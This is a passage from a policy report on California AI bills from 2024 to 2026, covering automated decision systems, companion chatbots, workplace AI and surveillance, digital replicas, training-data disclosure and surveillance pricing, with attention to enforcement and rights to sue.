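McNerney brought the bill back in 2026 and paired it with Bauer-Kahan's bill on third-party assessment, according to Webster's *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (2026). Her bill, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. The new SB 813 has the Government Operations Agency set up a process for approving "independent verification organizations" to assess large models, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (California State Senate, 2026), a news report on McNerney's website. Review is voluntary. Newsom signed both bills. Neither that news report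 nor *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's summary, mentions any protection from lawsuits, so McNerney had probably dropped the immunity by then.

### Automated decisions: AB 2930 and AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan's bills on hiring and housing software deal with discrimination that is harder to see. Amazon once built an experimental recruiting tool that gave applicants one to five stars, and its engineers found that it favoured men. An applicant with a low score would have had no way of knowing why. Her 2023 bill, AB 331, would have let people sue over such discrimination, but its successors left enforcement to public bodies.

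The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes two levels of enforcement. The California Privacy Protection Agency could have imposed the same daily fine as in AB 331 for not handing over an assessment, so a month's delay could have cost $300,000. The Civil Rights Department and public prosecutors could also have sued, and a judge could have added $25,000 per violation for discrimination. Companies would again have had 45 days to fix a problem. Those with fewer than 55 employees would not have had to assess their tools unless the tools had affected at least 1,000 people in the previous year.

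AB 2930 included an exemption that gave small firms some protection, and individuals could not sue under the bill. Google and the American Council of Life Insurers opposed it anyway. TechEquity Action and Legal Aid at Work supported it. The bill never got a final vote in the Senate.

AB 1018 followed in 2025. It again allowed only public enforcement, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (BillTrack50, 2025). The Assembly passed it 50 to 16, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 2 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 1018*, 2025). But by September it had more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025), and Bauer-Kahan postponed the final vote until 2026. She wanted more time for talks with opponents and the governor's office (StateScoop, 2025).

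She gave up a lot in those talks. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) shows that successive versions first dropped the right to opt out of an automated decision and the outside audits, and later the impact assessments. By August 2026 the bill mainly required developers to give their customers proper instructions. It required companies using the software to explain a decision and allow an appeal only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or much worse terms. Every version kept the right of public bodies to sue.

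The Orange County Business Council still objected. Its *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) calls the amendments "meaningful improvements" but argues that the bill would add a California liability scheme to existing privacy, employment and consumer law, and that the prospect of lawsuits would discourage small and midsize firms from adopting AI. The bill was ready for a Senate vote on 30 August, a day before the session's deadline. It didn't pass in time and is now dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

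Further amendments would probably not have satisfied OCBC. Bauer-Kahan had already removed the most expensive duties, and the council's remaining objection was to having any separate state law with civil liability.

### Companion chatbots: SB 243, AB 1064 and SB 1119

In 2025 the Legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Newsom acted on both bills on 13 October.

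Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to take extra precautions with minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

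Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. It would have banned offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, providing unsupervised therapy, having sexually explicit exchanges with a child or flattering the child excessively. The Attorney General could have sued for civil penalties, and a harmed child or a parent could have sued for damages.

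In his veto message, Newsom supported the goal and did not object to these lawsuits, but he thought the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors using such products. That worry was reasonable, because an operator can prove that it has a procedure for suicidal users but would struggle to prove that a chatbot that can discuss almost anything can't say something harmful. However, an operator can follow every procedure in SB 243 and still have a chatbot that hurts a child.

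SB 1119 of 2026, known as Adam's Law, is a compromise between the two. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it amends SB 243 to require a risk assessment for child users, independent child-safety audits, age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. A child who suffers "an actual harm", or a parent acting for the child, can sue. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. WilmerHale found no similar right to sue in the session's other AI and privacy bills, which all leave enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General.

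### Other bills of 2026

CalMatters lists fifteen bills for the Judiciary Committee's hearing of 30 June 2026, and SB 1119 is not among them. The committee may have heard it earlier in June. The list includes SB 1159, on AI transparency and governance, and SB 574, on attorneys and arbitrators, which the committee heard in five minutes. None of the bills listed for the committee's August hearings has AI in its title.

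The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a new law that stops lawyers from handing over core legal work to AI, which is probably SB 574. It also announces a law strengthening the AI Transparency Act. That could be SB 1159, though the title alone isn't enough to be sure.

AB 2575 would limit defences more than AB 316, which lets a defendant blame other people for their share of the harm. It covers software that helps doctors and nurses decide on diagnosis and treatment. Health workers would be free to override the software, and its developers and the hospitals using it could not defend a lawsuit by pointing to the worker's choice, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Without the bill, a nurse who follows bad advice could be blamed instead of the company that sold the software. With it, a developer could have to pay for an injury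 that a careful nurse would have prevented. The bill reached Newsom in September. His announcement mentions a law protecting the professional judgment of health workers who use AI, which could be AB 2575 or a related bill, AB 1979.

### Should injured people be able to sue?

Business groups regard private rights of action as the most dangerous part of these bills. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against, so a small company may settle just to end it, and vague duties make such lawsuits easier to bring. The Legislature accepted a version of this argument in 2026, when SB 690 removed the private right to sue under one part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. That part was written for devices that record which phone numbers someone calls, but plaintiffs had been using it to sue over ordinary website trackers.

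Consumer advocates reply that public enforcers can't keep up. TechEquity, whose affiliate co-sponsored AB 1018, wants private individuals as well as regulators to be able to hold companies to account. Wiener's answer to Patterson about SB 1047 supports this view. Wiener meant to reassure him that the Attorney General could bring only a few cases, but if that is true, most violations of a law that only the Attorney General enforces will go unpunished. This matters more for a hiring tool that rejects thousands of people without attracting notice than for a catastrophe, which any Attorney General would pursue.

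Removing the right to sue privately did not win over opponents of AB 2930 or AB 1018, yet SB 243 and SB 1119 became law with that right included. The most likely explanation is that the two chatbot laws affect fewer businesses. They apply to one kind of product, while AB 1018 would have affected employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals across the state.

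## Bills on work, likeness and personal data

AI bills on work, people's faces and voices, and personal data come to the Judiciary Committee because, much like the chatbot bills, they give someone a right that a court would have to enforce. A worker might sue over a dismissal that software recommended, or a singer's family over a recording made with a copy of her voice. The right to sue has survived better in the likeness bills than in the workplace bills. The committee has also heard far fewer of the workplace bills than its index suggests.

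### SB 7 and automated dismissals

SB 7 was Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill on employers' use of automated decision systems. It was narrower than AB 1018, which also covered hiring software, but it set out more detailed duties. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), the July version applied to public and private employers and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Employers would have had to keep a list of their systems and give workers 30 days' written notice before using one to help decide matters such as pay, shifts or promotion. Job applicants would have learned only that the employer used such software.

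The bill would also have banned employers from using a system to predict a worker's beliefs, intentions or emotional state, and from basing decisions mainly on customer ratings. The strictest rules were for discipline and dismissal, where employers could not have relied primarily on the software.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer for working too slowly, but its data doesn't show that her scanner was broken for two hours. Under the July text, a human reviewer would first have had to investigate and find supporting evidence. If the warehouse still dismissed her, she could have corrected the data and had 30 days to appeal to someone who had played no part in the decision. That person would have had 14 business days to answer. If she won, the warehouse would have had 21 business days to give her the job back.

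If the warehouse had ignored these rules, the Labor Commissioner could have taken up the case, or the packer, her union or a public prosecutor could have sued. The penalty would have been $500 per violation, and the packer could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. These provisions gave Judiciary a clear reason to examine the bill.

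The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored SB 7, and the California Nurses Association supported it. McNerney argued that AI had to stay "a tool controlled by humans". The Privacy Committee's staff added that some of these tools don't work. They cited research on software that rates job applicants from video answers, which found that putting on glasses or altering the background could change the scores. This finding is a good reason to distrust such software, but it concerns hiring, where SB 7 required little more than a notice.

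The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which included local governments. CalChamber's *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025) calls SB 7 a "Cost Driver" and argues that its requirements would be impractical for employers of every size, discourage them from using the tools and expose them to expensive lawsuits.

The Assembly referred SB 7 to three policy committees: Labor and Employment, Privacy, and Judiciary. Labor passed it 5 to 0 on 25 June, and Privacy passed it 9 to 4 on 16 July and sent it straight to Appropriations, according to the history in LegiScan's *CA SB7*. Kalra's Judiciary Committee never voted on it. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) likewise lists votes only from Labor and Privacy. The Senate Judiciary Committee had passed an earlier version 11 to 2 in April.

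SB 7 then lost most of the provisions that the Judiciary Committee would have examined. A later California Legislature analysis shows that the Assembly removed workers' rights to sue, appeal and correct errors, and replaced the penalty per violation with a flat amount. This must have happened in the amendments of 2 or 5 September, since the right to sue was still in the version that the Privacy Committee heard. A dismissed worker could still have seen the data used in the decision, but could not have made the employer correct it.

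Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 despite these concessions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and to "overly broad restrictions" on how employers could use them. Both objections were to the employer's duties, so limiting who could sue would not have addressed them. The same was true of his objections to AB 1064, the chatbot bill he vetoed the same day.

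### Surveillance at work

Two other bills from 2025 dealt with the monitoring that often supplies these systems with data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)* (2025) describes how employers have moved from security cameras and badge readers to software that tracks almost everything an employee does. The committee's staff accepted that such tools may improve productivity and security. Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee were firmer in *AB 1221 (Bryan)* (2025), writing that people should not have to give up their privacy to get a job.

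AB 1221, by Isaac Bryan, would have regulated workplace surveillance tools and employers' use of the data. The Assembly again chose the Labor, Privacy and Judiciary committees to hear the bill, and again only the first two voted on it. Labor passed it 5 to 0 and Privacy 10 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1221*. The Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May 2025, and it died the following January.

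AB 1331, by Sade Elhawary, took longer but became law. It was also referred to Judiciary, but Plural's *AB1331* lists no official analysis from that committee, so it almost certainly had no hearing there either. The Assembly passed the bill 55 to 15 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 2 in July, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1331* (2025). It then spent months on the Senate's inactive file. The Senate passed it on 31 August 2026, and it became law on 30 September, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1331*.

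The new law, AB 1331, limits workplace surveillance tools. When employees go into a bathroom, they can leave behind any tools they carry or wear, with some exceptions. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1331*, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of up to $500 per violation.

### The workplace bills of 2026

*California Unions Lobby for Workplace AI Rules* (Oxford, February 2026) reported that unions were again pushing for rules on AI at work. The Assembly sent six of the two-year session's seven main workplace bills to Judiciary, but the committee heard only SB 947.

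| Bill | Subject | In Assembly Judiciary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions about workers | Referred, not heard | Vetoed |
| AB 1221 (2025) | Surveillance tools and worker data | Referred, not heard | Held in Appropriations |
| AB 1331 (2025–26) | Surveillance tools, including in bathrooms | Referred, apparently not heard | Enacted in 2026 |
| SB 947 (2026) | Automated discipline and dismissal | Passed 8–3 with amendments | Enacted |
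| AB 1883 (2026) | Surveillance tools | Referred, not heard | Enacted |
| AB 1898 (2026) | Notice of workplace AI tools | Referred, moved on without a vote | Apparently stopped in Appropriations |
| SB 951 (2026) | Notice when technology displaces workers | Not referred | Enacted |

SB 947 was McNerney's second attempt at SB 7. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker, and requires a person to oversee and verify the decision when software assists with it (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). As introduced, it would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). "Solely" is weaker than the "primarily" in SB 7's July text, because an employer could give the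 software's recommendation a lot of weight as long as somebody properly checked it.

Judiciary passed SB 947 on 30 June, with one member not voting. The Legislature amended the bill eight times, and Judiciary's amendments were the seventh set, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947*. Privacy had amended it a week earlier. The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August, the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 947* lists Kalra, who chaired the Judiciary hearing, as one of the bill's three coauthors.

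Kalra's committee was the only judiciary committee in either house to hear SB 947, so its review of that bill mattered more than a review of SB 7 would have. The Senate sent SB 7 to its own Judiciary Committee in 2025, but in 2026 it sent SB 947 to its Labor Committee and its Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee.

Neither the Assembly nor the Senate sent AB 1883, Bryan's successor to AB 1221, to its Judiciary Committee. The spring version barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer whether a worker was taking part in legally protected activity, draw conclusions from the way someone walks, or collect data from the nervous system, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). The Assembly's Privacy Committee passed the bill 11 to 2 on 16 April and sent it directly to Appropriations, as LegiScan's *CA AB1883* shows.

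Employers' groups gave conflicting accounts of whether workers could sue under AB 1883. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) warned on 4 September that they could. The California Hospital Association, which also opposed the bill, reported that Bryan's amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee had removed that right. The hospitals' account is probably correct, since it identifies the stage at which the text changed. If so, a fiscal committee decided whether workers could sue, a question that neither house's judiciary committee had considered. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

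AB 1898, by Nick Schultz, addressed notice, one of Newsom's main complaints about SB 7. It would have required employers to give workers at least 90 days' notice before introducing a "workplace AI tool", a term that covered both decision systems and AI surveillance, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1898 (Schultz)* (2026). That was three times the notice period in SB 7. The same two union groups sponsored it. The bill reached Judiciary on 25 March, but on 9 April the Assembly moved it to Appropriations under Rule 96, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1898*. It probably went no further, since GovBuddy's *AB 1898* still lists the 20 March version as the latest text.

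California already requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, amends that law to address jobs displaced by technology. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) explains that policymakers lack reliable data on when AI and other automation contribute to layoffs or hiring freezes. The Assembly sent the bill only to its Labor and Privacy committees, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951*, and passed it 56 to 15. It became law on 30 September.

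Lack of time probably explains some of the missing Judiciary hearings. Just before the summer break, the Privacy Committee passed SB 7 the day after Judiciary had sat into the night. It passed AB 1221 two days after Judiciary's crowded hearing of 29 April. Lack of time explains AB 1898 less well, because the bill had been with Judiciary for two weeks when the Assembly moved it, and the committee was due to meet again on 14 April. The committee may have seen little to review in AB 1898, which was mostly a notice requirement. The lack of a hearing for AB 1883 is harder to explain, because the bill included a right for workers to sue, which usually brings a bill to Judiciary.

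### Faces, voices and digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a person's voice or appearance that could pass for the real thing. California already recognised a "right of publicity", which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The likeness bills mostly extended that right or made it easier to enforce.

AB 1836, by Bauer-Kahan, is one of two 2024 laws that deal with performers. Anyone who uses a digital replica of a deceased performer in a film, programme or recording without the rights holder's consent can owe $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The law makes exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff listed it under the scope of liability.

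AB 2602, Kalra's own bill, protects living performers when they sign contracts and was sponsored by SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. A studio cannot enforce a clause that lets it use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating the terms. An extra who signed away "all digital uses" on the morning of a shoot, without such representation, could therefore still refuse to be replaced by a copy. The law removes the studio's contractual defence but creates no new penalty.

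The 2025 bills dealt more with what a court can order. SB 683, by Senator Dave Cortese, makes clear that people whose identity is exploited commercially without their consent can seek an injunction, a court order to stop. It also sets a deadline for complying with a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue while the case is ongoing. If a car dealer advertises with an AI copy of a radio presenter's voice, she needs the advertisement taken down while it is still running, because damages two years later would be of limited use to her.

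AB 621, also by Bauer-Kahan, targets "nudification" apps and websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. It expands the existing legal remedies and applies them to online services that knowingly or recklessly help such sites operate. Those services are easier to find than the person who made an image, who may be anonymous or have no money. Judiciary had the bill on its consent list in April 2025, so its members evidently did not expect a dispute. Newsom signed AB 621 and SB 683.

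He vetoed SB 11, by Senator Angelique Ashby, which had four parts:

- sellers of tools that make digital replicas would have had to warn users about the legal risks of misusing them
- realistic replicas would have expressly come under the right of publicity
- using a replica to impersonate someone would have counted as the crime of false impersonation
- the Judicial Council, on which Kalra sits, would have had to address AI-generated evidence in court.

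Newsom said it was "unclear whether a warning would be sufficient to dissuade wrongdoers". That is a fair criticism of the bill's first part, since a pop-up message is unlikely to deter someone planning to impersonate a stranger. It doesn't apply to the other three parts, which were closer to Judiciary's usual work. A governor must accept or reject a policy bill as a whole, so including the warning put all four parts at risk.

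### Training data and personalised prices

AB 412, another Bauer-Kahan bill, was the only one under "Intellectual Property" in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's 2025 index. It would require developers of generative AI to give copyright owners a way to find out whether their registered works had been used to train a model. Owners currently have no easy way to check this before they sue. Copyright is federal law, so California has little room to decide whether such training is legal, but it can try to help owners find out whether they have a case. The bill passed the Assembly and was waiting in the Senate Judiciary Committee at the end of 2025.

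AB 446, by Chris Ward, deals with "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses what it knows about a customer to decide what that customer pays. By late 2025 the bill covered only grocery shops and would have barred them from using personal information to set customised price increases. A shop could not, for instance, have charged a customer more for nappies because her purchases suggested that she had just had a baby. According to the Privacy Committee's summary, discounts would have remained legal.

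AB 325, the 2025 antitrust law, covers competitors that share an algorithm, while AB 446 is about a single shop charging customers different prices. A related Senate bill, SB 259, would have stopped businesses from using certain data from a customer's device to set online prices. AB 446 and SB 259 each passed their first house and ended 2025 on the inactive file in the second.

### AI in court filings

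Lawyers' use of AI is the one subject here that clearly belongs to Judiciary even when a bill creates no penalty or right to sue, because the committee regularly handles bills on attorneys and the State Bar. In 2024 Josh Lowenthal introduced AB 2811, on attorneys who use AI in preparing court filings. It died in the committee, but Lowenthal may have dropped it himself, so this is not good evidence that members opposed the idea. The committee returned to the subject in June 2026, when it heard SB 574.
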